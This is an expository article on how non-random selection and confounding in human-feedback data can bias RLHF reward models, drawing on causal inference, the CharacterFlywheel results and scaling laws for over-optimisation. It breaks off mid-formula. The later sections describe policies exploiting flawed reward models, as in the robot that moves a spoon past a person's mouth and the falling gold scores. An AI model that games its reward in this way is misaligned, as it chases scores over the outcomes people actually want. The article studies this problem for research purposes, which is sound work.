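# Confounding in feedback data collected from earlier versions of a model

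## How is a reward model trained, and which answers get rated?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of model answers. Companies use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. RLHF depends on a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers train the reward model on human ratings of responses, and most of those responses came from earlier versions of the model they now want to improve.

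Developers chose the prompts, an earlier version of the model produced the responses, filters removed some of them, and a particular group of people judged the rest, so the rated responses are not a random sample. The scores may therefore reflect the old version's tendencies and those raters' tastes as well as what people in general prefer. Hospital records have the same weakness, since they reflect both what a treatment does and which patients doctors gave it to. Statisticians call one form of this problem confounding.

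### The training cycle

In most RLHF, people compare answers, because comparing is easier than writing. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that hired contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model was a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. This policy then generated between four and nine responses to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, and contractors ranked them. A ranking of four responses yields six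 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair, together with its prompt and the contractor's choice, is one item of preference data.

The team trained a reward model on these pairs, then used its scores in place of human ratings. The policy wrote responses to a third set of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of high-scoring responses. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that strays too far can get high scores for answers that people do not like.

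Ouyang and colleagues noted that the last two steps can repeat, with the improved policy writing new responses, people comparing them, and a new reward model training the next policy. Most of their own comparisons, however, came from policies trained on demonstrations. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions, gathering new preference data on the latest version before each round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, and *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), reports that Meta's social chatbots went through 15 versions. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF in production is rarely a single pass.

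*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the training cycle as an algorithm. In round k, the policy from round k − 1 writes two responses to each prompt, and a rater picks one. The developer merges the new comparisons with the old, trains a reward model on the merged set, and trains policy k on the reward model's scores. When merging, the developer can keep only the newest comparisons, keep all of them, or keep a sample from every round. For Llama 3, Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference data it had at the time. By the sixth round, that data included judgements of answers from models several generations old.

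The logging policy is the earlier model version, along with any filters or routing around it, whose responses people saw and rated. The target policy is the new model that developers want to train or evaluate with those ratings.

### From comparisons to scores

Nearly every reward model turns choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about how judges choose between two items. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks the first item equals its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Strengths have to be positive, while a neural network can output any number, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, writes each strength as e raised to a score r. For a prompt x with responses A and B this gives

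P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The gap is 1, so A has e ≈ 2.72 times the strength of B, and the chance that a rater prefers A is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that an amount added to the scores can even vary from prompt to prompt and still cancel out, as long as both responses to a prompt receive it. A raw score therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

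Training searches for the scores under which the choices people actually made are most probable. It does so by minimising a loss, which for a single comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

With the same gap of 1, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the rater chose A. If the rater chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training narrows the gap. If a hundred people compare the same two answers and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, so the fitted scores reproduce the odds in the data.

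Real preference data rarely contain such repeats. Often only one person judges a given pair, and people disagree. The InstructGPT contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model has to generalize from each text to similar ones, and what it learns depends on which texts were in the sample. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show this dependence in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they write the loss as an average over the comparisons that arise under one particular policy, the one whose answers people rated.

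### Five points of selection

Five choices shape the sample of rated answers: which prompts a developer uses, which model version answers them, which responses survive filtering, who has the chance to rate them, and whether that person does. These choices bias the learned scores only under certain conditions, but they occur in every large feedback dataset.

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models by hand. They left out customers who used the models in production and capped each user ID at 200 prompts. The Playground users were trying an earlier version of InstructGPT, so that model influenced the prompts as well as the answers, because people adapt their prompts to the model they are using. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, for example, so the team had to ask its contractors to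 write some before it could train the first InstructGPT.

**Which version answers.** For Llama 3, Meta had its annotators compare responses from several models after each round, with the two responses to each prompt coming from different models. Meta trained a code expert and used it to collect the human annotations for code, and it used a multilingual expert for languages other than English. So the topic or language of a prompt partly determined which model's style the annotators saw.

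Some responses are filtered out before anyone rates them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with responses from 17 models, excluded tasks with potentially unsafe prompts or responses. Other responses are filtered out because of how they were rated. In the safety data for Llama 2, annotators marked which response they preferred and whether each one was safe. Meta excluded every pair in which they had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also like safer responses better. That may be true, but the filtered data can't be used to test it because the counterexamples were removed.

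For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers judged crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The researchers conjectured that people who write well also judge well, and did not select workers for their agreement about which answers were better. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace produced data much faster than the others and supplied about 80% of it.

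OpenAI used a screening test to choose its roughly 40 contractors, and this selection seems to have had little effect on which answers they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without the test, and that group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the contractors also predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for contractors in the training data. However, both checks covered a narrow population, since the second group came from the same vendors as the first.

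Contractors are paid to rate the answers they see, though even OpenAI's were told to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Ordinary users rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample produced about 36,000 conversation turns and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. For chat assistants more broadly, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% of users giving feedback.

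A user's decision to rate may depend on the answer, which is a bigger problem than a low rating rate alone, since that would only make the data sparse. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), users tend to leave feedback because something delighted them or, far more often, because something broke. When the chance of a response being rated depends on the response or the user, this is called selection into feedback.

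### Treatment, outcome and confounder

Medical researchers have long worked with records in which someone chose each patient's treatment, and their vocabulary fits feedback data well. A common example compares two operations for kidney stones, A and B. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reports that A succeeded in 78% of patients overall and B in 83%. Yet A did better both among patients with small stones and among patients with large ones.

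The size of the stones explains the reversal. Across both operations, treatment succeeded for 88% of small stones and 72% of large ones, according to *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*. Operation A was used on a disproportionate share of the large stones, which lowered its average. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace such reversals to an overlooked third variable that is spread unevenly over the groups. Weighting each operation's success rates for small and large stones by the share of each size among all patients corrects for this imbalance, and A then has the higher success rate.

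In this example, the operation is the *treatment* and success is the *outcome*. Every patient has two *potential outcomes*, one for each operation, but the records include only the outcome of the operation the patient had. Stone size is a *confounder* because it affected both which operation a patient got and how well it went. The *propensity* is the probability that a patient with a given stone size got operation A. *Overlap* means that patients with each stone size had some chance of getting either operation. If the surgeons had used A on every large stone and B on every small one, no number of records could have separated the effect of the operation from the effect of stone size.

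Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply causal inference terms to preference data. The treatment is the prompt and two responses shown to a rater, and the outcome is the rating. A potential outcome is the rating a person would give to a particular pair of responses, whether or not that person ever saw it. A reward model has to predict ratings that were never observed, because the target policy will write responses that nobody has compared.

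Their example of a confounder is medical expertise. Doctors ask about niche topics and get complex answers full of jargon, and they are also more likely than other people to like such answers. Expertise is a confounder, like stone size, because it affects both the answers a rater sees and how the rater judges them. If a dataset doesn't record who the experts are, an analyst has no direct way to compare ratings from people with similar expertise.

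Propensity has two parts, the probability that the system showed a response and the probability that the person who saw it left a rating. A model's developers know part of the first because a language model computes a probability for every response it samples, whereas a hospital usually has to estimate how likely its surgeons were to choose an operation. Ackermann and colleagues base their method on these computed probabilities. But the probabilities leave out the filters and routing around the model, which also belong to the logging policy. Nobody has a comparable record for the second part, such as how likely a developer at Google is to stop work to rate a response.

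Overlap requires that every kind of rater had some chance of seeing every kind of response. No dataset can meet this condition for whole texts, because it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap only for features such as topic, tone and length. For example, if every question about work got a formal answer, we cannot tell from the ratings whether the people who asked would have preferred an informal one.

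## When does non-random selection bias a reward model?

A reward model can learn correct preferences from a non-random sample, depending on how the raters, answers and ratings were matched. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three conditions from causal inference to preference data. When all three hold, the preference rate in the data equals the rate developers want to know.

### The three conditions

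Let the potential outcome L(x; y, y′) be 1 if a person shown prompt x and responses y and y′ would prefer y, and 0 if they would prefer y′. Let X, Y and Y′ be the prompt and responses the person actually saw, and L the choice they made.

- *Consistency*: L = L(X; Y, Y′). The choice in the data is the person's potential outcome for the pair they saw.
- *Unconfoundedness*: L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′). Knowing which texts a person saw tells an analyst nothing about how that person would judge any given pair.
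- *Positivity*: 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1. Every prompt and pair of responses had some chance of appearing.

Together these give

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is the share of all people who would prefer y to y′, and the right side is the share who did among those who saw the pair. Unconfoundedness means that the people who saw the pair have the same average potential outcome as everyone else, and positivity means that such people exist. Consistency lets the analyst replace their potential outcomes with the choices in the data. Applying the inverse sigmoid to the resulting share gives the difference in reward between y and y′.

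Consistency can fail. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) discusses it for systems that recommend music or podcasts, where it means that a user's reaction depends only on the item recommended at that moment. This may be false on a page with several items or on a platform where users influence one another. Long chats have a similar problem, since a person's rating of the fifth answer may depend on the first four. An analyst can deal with this by treating the whole conversation so far as the prompt.

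If a characteristic of the rater, C, is a confounder, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require unconfoundedness and positivity to hold among raters with the same value of C. This form of positivity is called the overlap condition. The analyst then estimates a separate preference rate for each value of C. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and weaker ones are sometimes enough when the data come from several environments.

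### Experts and novices

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 expert users and 1,000 novices, and gives each user one answer, either detailed or brief. Experts approve of 80% of detailed answers and 85% of brief ones, while novices approve of 40% and 45%. Approval is therefore 5 percentage points higher for brief answers in both groups. The old model could read user profiles, and it gave detailed answers to 80% of the experts and 20% of the novices.

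| | Detailed answers | Approvals | Brief answers | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 800 | 640 (80%) | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| Novices | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| Everyone in the log | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 1,000 | 530 (53%) |
| If all 2,000 users got this style | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 2,000 | 1,300 (65%) |

In the log, detailed answers have a higher approval rate than the others, 72% to 53%, because four fifths of them went to experts, who approve of most answers. A reward model trained only on these texts and ratings would learn to score detailed answers higher, and a new model trained on its scores would give everyone detailed answers, which they like less.

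The bias disappears if the log includes the profile and the reward model takes it as an input. The comparison is then 80% against 85% among experts and 40% against 45% among novices. Averaging the two equally large groups gives 60% and 65%, and reweighting the ratings by how likely each kind of user was to get each style gives the same figures. If the profile is logged but not used, a reward model that receives only the prompt and the response will still make the same mistake.

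More ratings of the same kind would not help either. With 2,000 ratings, the 19-point lead has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 200,000 ratings, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points, but the estimate is still wrong by 24 points.

Comparisons would have prevented this particular bias. If each person had compared a detailed answer with a brief one, the experts' general leniency would have raised both scores equally and cancelled out. A confounder biases comparisons only if it affects which answer people choose. Suppose experts choose the detailed answer 70% of the time and novices choose it 30% of the time. If the old model shows both answers to 800 experts and 200 novices, detailed answers win 62% of the comparisons, but they would win only 50% if all 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices made the choice.

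### What the logging policy can and cannot do

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that unconfoundedness is "about who scores the texts and not their contents". The old model may have written long answers on subjects where it was accurate, which would make length and accuracy correlated throughout the data. A reward model would then have difficulty learning which of the two people like. But the ratings would not be misleading, because the data include the full text that each rater responded to.

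A surgeon's reason for choosing an operation, such as the size of a kidney stone, also affects the patient's recovery directly. By contrast, what a language model writes depends on its weights and its input, which can affect a randomly chosen rater only through the text. So if the data contain the full text and the developer assigns raters at random, the logging policy can leave gaps in the data but cannot confound the ratings.

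As Douglas and colleagues point out, even without random raters, unconfoundedness holds by construction when a logging policy picks items at random, with probabilities that depend only on recorded information about the user. The analyst then has to account for that information. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives the medical version of this requirement, which is that the data must capture everything relevant that clinicians used to choose a treatment. In the example above, the old model corresponds to the clinician, and the profile was missing from the data.

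Developers often don't assign raters at random. For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses to it, so people with different interests saw different texts. If the model's only input is the prompt, its answers to a given prompt still don't depend on who wrote it, and the ratings correctly reflect the preferences of people who write that prompt. Bias arises when a reward model applies what experts liked on specialist questions to the questions novices ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated such a case, in which raters' aims shaped both their prompts and their choices.

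Random assignment does not remove disagreement between people. Experts and novices may still want different answers. Even when the average preference is correct, a model tuned to it may serve one group badly, so developers still have to decide whose preferences to prioritize.

A theorem in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) makes clear what the gaps can do. They prove that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of

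the average over compared pairs of KL(true preference rate ‖ predicted preference rate)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a predicted probability is from the true one, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The average divergence weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. When raters are assigned at random, the old model's behavior determines these weights but doesn't affect the true probabilities. If the reward model can match every true probability, the divergence is zero for every pair and the weights make no difference.

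The weights matter in two cases. A pair that never appears has a weight of zero, so the reward model has to extrapolate to it. A reward model that cannot match all the rates at once will fit best where the weights are largest, on the kinds of answers the old model wrote most. The theorem does not rule out bias from a confounder, because the "true" rate in the formula is the rate among the people who judged the pair.

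### Five problems under one name

People often use "confounding" to mean any distortion in feedback data. That includes at least five separate problems, and collecting more data of the same kind fixes few of them.

| Problem | Example | Does more data of the same kind cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | The old model read user profiles that the data omit | No |
| Selection into feedback | Annoyed users are likelier to rate an answer if it was long | No |
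| Lack of overlap | No expert in the data got a brief answer | Only if the gap arose by chance |
| Covariate shift under misspecification | The old model wrote mostly short answers, and the reward model cannot represent an ideal length | No |
| Changed raters or guidelines | Raters put helpfulness first for one version and safety first for the next | No, if the developer pools the versions |

### Confounders that the data omit

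Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) give an example of an unmeasured confounder in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*: unrecorded weather may affect both whether a driver brakes and whether an accident follows. In feedback data, the most likely unmeasured confounders are information that was in the old model's input but is not in the reward model's, such as a user profile or notes from earlier conversations. A rater's aim can also be a confounder, because it shapes the prompt.

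Assistants with a memory make this a practical concern. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair was written using their personal memories and the other was written without them. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. Even when given the memories as input, existing reward models predicted participants' clear preferences with an average accuracy of only 58.8%, while a model built to learn how memory use affects preferences reached 72.8%. Giving a reward model the missing variable may therefore not be enough if it wasn't trained to use it. The study does not measure confounding, because each person judged both kinds of answer, but a deployed assistant could easily produce it if its memory shapes the only answer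 a user sees.

*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) simulates a case similar to the table of experts and novices. One item pleases 70% of all users, and another pleases every member of a niche group and nobody else. The logging policy usually gives each user the more suitable item, but the log omits the user's group. If the groups are equal in size and the policy errs 10% of the time, 90% of the people who got the niche item would like it, compared with 50% of all users. Even with two million simulated records, the estimator wrongly chose the niche item unless the policy's choices were close to random.

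The usual checks on logged data do not reveal a hidden confounder. One compares how often each item appears with the propensities the analyst is using. Another tests whether the importance weights average to 1, where each weight measures how much more likely the target policy is than the logging policy to produce a record. Jeunen and London prove that if the analyst estimates the propensities by counting items, both checks pass even when there is a hidden confounder. The analyst therefore needs to know, from a source other than the logs, what information the old model had access to.

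### Selection into feedback

Medical researchers often use "selection bias" to describe confounding, where the groups they compare differ in some important way. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, reserves the term for cases where the way people or outcomes enter the study distorts the association. This distortion can remain after an analyst has dealt with every confounder. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* explains that if both the treatment and the outcome affect who enters the data, analyzing only those who entered can create an association that does not exist in the population.

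Even when users are assigned answers at random, feedback can be biased if the type of answer affects which users rate it. Suppose a developer shows detailed answers to 1,000 random users and brief answers to another 1,000, and each style satisfies 600 of them. In both groups, 2% of satisfied users leave a thumbs-up, so each style gets 12. Of the dissatisfied users, 2% leave a thumbs-down after a brief answer, but 6% do after a detailed one because it wasted more of their time. Brief answers therefore get 8 thumbs-down and detailed answers get 24. The log shows 60% approval for brief answers and 33% for detailed ones, although users like the two equally. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely as satisfied users to rate either style, both would have 33% approval and the comparison would be fair.

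Clicks and copies carry the same risk. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some responses are more likely than others to get any reaction, and that such data have no definite negatives. A user who copies nothing may have disliked the answer or read it and been satisfied.

Opinion polls show that a larger sample does not necessarily remove selection bias. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that two very large surveys overestimated vaccination by double digits, despite steps to reduce selection bias. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on the 2024 US presidential election, gives the mathematics. If people's willingness to respond is correlated with their answer, and both this correlation and the response rate stay constant, the error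 measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. With a hundred times as many responses, the estimate is ten times as many standard errors from the true value. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng named this the Big Data Paradox in 2018, because more data make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

### Gaps in what people saw

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish gaps that arise by chance in a sample, which more data can fill, from gaps built into a population. For example, doctors avoid giving penicillin to allergic patients, so even a larger sample will contain hardly any who took it. In another of their examples, all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics received a treatment. If each had a 1% chance of not receiving it, a sample of 15 would contain no untreated person 86% of the time, but a larger sample would eventually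 include some. The 15 observations would look the same if that chance were zero, in which case no sample of any size would include an untreated person.

If a filter removes a type of answer, logging more feedback data will not fill the gap. A gap can also arise by chance if the old model almost never wrote a type of answer, and filling it can then take an impractical amount of data. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance are selective*, a study of New Zealanders, had this second problem. In any year, only 2–3% of people who did not attend services took up monthly attendance. Even with six waves of data and machine-learning methods, the study could not reliably estimate what would happen if all of them did.

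Zivich and colleagues point out that a statistical model can fill a gap in its data only by assuming something about the missing cases. A reward model does this whenever it scores a new text. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show that this can fail badly in simulated robot tasks. They generated the preferences from a known reward, so no rater could have confounded them. In one task, a robot had to feed a person. The reward model trained on about 52,000 comparisons predicted 97.6% of new ones correctly, but a robot trained on its scores succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

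In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore tracked the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Test accuracy did not reveal the error because the spoon came from the front in the test examples too. In other robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models soon stopped improving with more comparisons because the additional samples reinforced their reliance on the wrong features.

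Language data offer a milder example. Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction-following comparisons, using labels from a stronger reward model. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with those labels 82% of the time, while the two trained on mainly safety-related comparisons agreed 74–75% of the time. Since the sample sizes were equal, the difference came from what the datasets contained, including how well their comparisons covered the test material.

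### When the reward model cannot fit the preferences

Suppose people like answers of about 300 words best, but a reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. If the old model mostly wrote between 50 and 300 words, with a few longer answers, the reward model will learn that longer is better. That rule is right for most of the logged answers but wrong for a new model that writes 500 words or more. The mix of texts has changed but people's ratings of each text have not, which makes this a covariate shift. The shift does harm because the reward model is misspecified. Overlap is not the problem, since the data include long answers.

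Collecting more answers from the old model would not change the learned rule, but giving extra weight to the long answers could reverse it. A more flexible reward model could learn the ideal length from the few long answers without weighting.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for a broad class of statistical models. Ordinary training on the old data is as good as any method, up to a constant factor, if the model can represent the truth, but importance weighting can work better if it cannot. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this distinction to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work in 2000.

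Researchers disagree about which case applies in practice. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, while *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* holds that misspecification does occur. There is a further reason to doubt that reward models are well specified. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so no network, however large, can use it to represent people who on average prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit data in which the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one. Some of the preference data described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* rank an edited response above the two originals.

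Pukdee and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000. When the Bradley-Terry model could represent the preferences, the average error in the predicted preference rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When it could not, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points, and part of the remaining error would persist however many comparisons were added.

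### Raters and guidelines that change

A covariate shift leaves people's ratings of each text unchanged, but over several model versions the ratings can change too. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions to contractors during the InstructGPT project. They 
told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

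Developers who pool ratings from several rounds, as Meta did for Llama 3, mix any such changes together. The model version also changes from round to round, so the date of a rating can affect both which answers people see and how they judge them. The date is therefore a confounder, but it is often recorded, so the analyst can compare answers within a round. However, if raters judged each version only under its own guidelines, the analyst cannot tell whether a version scored higher because it was better or because its guidelines were more lenient. Adding ratings made under the current guidelines reduces the influence of the old ones but does not remove it.

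*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a simple check for "labeler drift", a gradual change in the criteria raters use. In most batches, OpenAI's researchers included comparisons of reference summaries with summaries from the same baseline model, and they tracked how often raters preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant, so drift was probably small in that project.

People also change their minds without any change in the guidelines. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. Such inconsistency averages out over many ratings as long as it has no common direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions might sometimes push many raters' judgements the same way for a long time, in which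 case averaging would preserve the shift. They have not measured this effect. Preference datasets often have timestamps but usually lack records of workload, breaks and what a rater saw earlier, so an analyst who suspected such a shift would have little data with which to adjust for it.

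## How well does a reward model judge answers from later versions?

*Llama 2* (2023) warned that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy starts writing new kinds of answers, so Meta's engineers refreshed their comparisons before each round of tuning. In CharacterFlywheel, a later Meta project, Nie and colleagues measured the problem most directly by testing reward models on batches of ratings collected after the models were trained.

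### The CharacterFlywheel cycle

CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for improving the chatbots that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by March 2025. After the launch, each new version learned partly from users' conversations with earlier ones.

A cycle begins with logged conversations. Meta removes those that fail safety or privacy checks, thins out near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators then produce two kinds of preference data. For static data, they read a logged conversation and rank alternative final responses. For interactive data, they chat with a character and judge its responses turn by turn. The alternatives come from a pool of models or from a model told to rewrite a response, so one batch of ratings covers responses from several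 models. Meta also filters the pairs by how much the two responses differ in length and number of emojis.

Meta trains a new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It then fine-tunes a new chat model from Llama 3.1 70B on data that includes high-scoring responses, and applies reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores. Finally, it runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product. Typically, 10% of traffic goes to the new version and 10% to the current one for seven days. Meta reports engagement breadth, the average share of the test period in which users were active, and engagement depth, the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

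### Four reward models, four batches

Nie and colleagues trained one reward model each month from September to December 2024, using all the data up to that month, and tested every model on every batch. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model and the annotator preferred the same response, first for static data and then for interactive data. Guessing would give 50%.

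| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The September reward model agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the static comparisons from its own batch, but on only 56–58% of those from the next three batches. On interactive chats, agreement fell from 60.8% to about 50%, or chance. Almost all of the drop came within a month, and accuracy then stayed roughly level. If preferences or answers had drifted slowly away from the September data, accuracy should have kept falling. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences.

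The later comparisons might have been harder, because a model's answers may become more alike as it improves, and accuracy depends heavily on how different two answers are. In *Llama 2*, the safety reward model was right about 94.3% of the pairs in which annotators had called one answer "significantly better", but only 55.3% of the pairs they could barely tell apart. But difficulty cannot explain the CharacterFlywheel result, because the December reward model was right about 74.2% of the December pairs, while the September model was right about only 57.5% of the same pairs.

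The December model's larger training set doesn't seem to be the main reason either. The October reward model was trained on one more batch than the September model, yet did no better on November's static comparisons (55.7% against 55.8%). Data from the same batch helped most. Some of that advantage may be superficial, since test pairs from a batch may share characters, topics and annotators with the training pairs.

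### What changed between the batches

The prompts, the responses and the raters could all have changed between batches, and the table cannot separate their effects. Meta's 11 September version let users request images from its characters, and the 30 September version could also send images unprompted, so people may have started different conversations. The pool of models that supplied the responses could change too. Nie and colleagues say they kept the annotation guidelines consistent, with minimal adjustments, but they also changed some of the questions they asked annotators as new features and failures appeared.

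If only the prompts and responses changed, the September ratings were still correct and the reward model failed to generalize from them. If annotators began to apply different criteria, some of the September ratings were out of date. Asking current annotators to rate the September responses again would help distinguish these explanations.

The table is also a poor test for confounding, because a confounder that affected every batch in the same way would distort the training and test comparisons alike, and the reward model's accuracy could stay high.

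Noisy ratings make the size of the drop harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, Meta had three annotators judge each pair. Training on these judgements raised a reward model's agreement with one randomly chosen annotator from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, agreement rose from 66.8% to as much as 71.0%. A reward model with 51% accuracy against single ratings could therefore still have a little skill at judging answers.

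A judge's accuracy on new answers is easier to interpret when the task has an answer key, because raters cannot change their criteria. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge over 25,600 answers per training run as the policy changed. The judge's stated probabilities differed from the policy's true accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, and its errors did not grow during training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), judges trained on other models' answers improved on held-out answers from those models, but using them to train a different policy did not improve that policy's performance. An older judge can therefore still work on a changed policy, but a good score on the old answers does not guarantee that it will.

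### Over-optimisation

Training also pushes a policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's scores but doesn't improve the answers, or makes them worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, devised the experiment that most later studies have adapted. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell.

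They measured this distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original. One of their two methods of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back at its starting value at d = α / β. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

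Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response with a proxy score 2 points above the mean then has an expected true reward 1 point above the mean. Choosing responses with high scores brings only half the improvement that the scores suggest, but it doesn't make the answers worse on average. Gao and colleagues point out that a falling gold score requires a different kind of noise or some other failure.

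Ackermann and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to covariate shift under misspecification, for example when a reward model trained mostly on short answers learns that longer is always better. They correct for the shift with importance weighting.

How far a policy can usefully move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the true improvement cannot exceed

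σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

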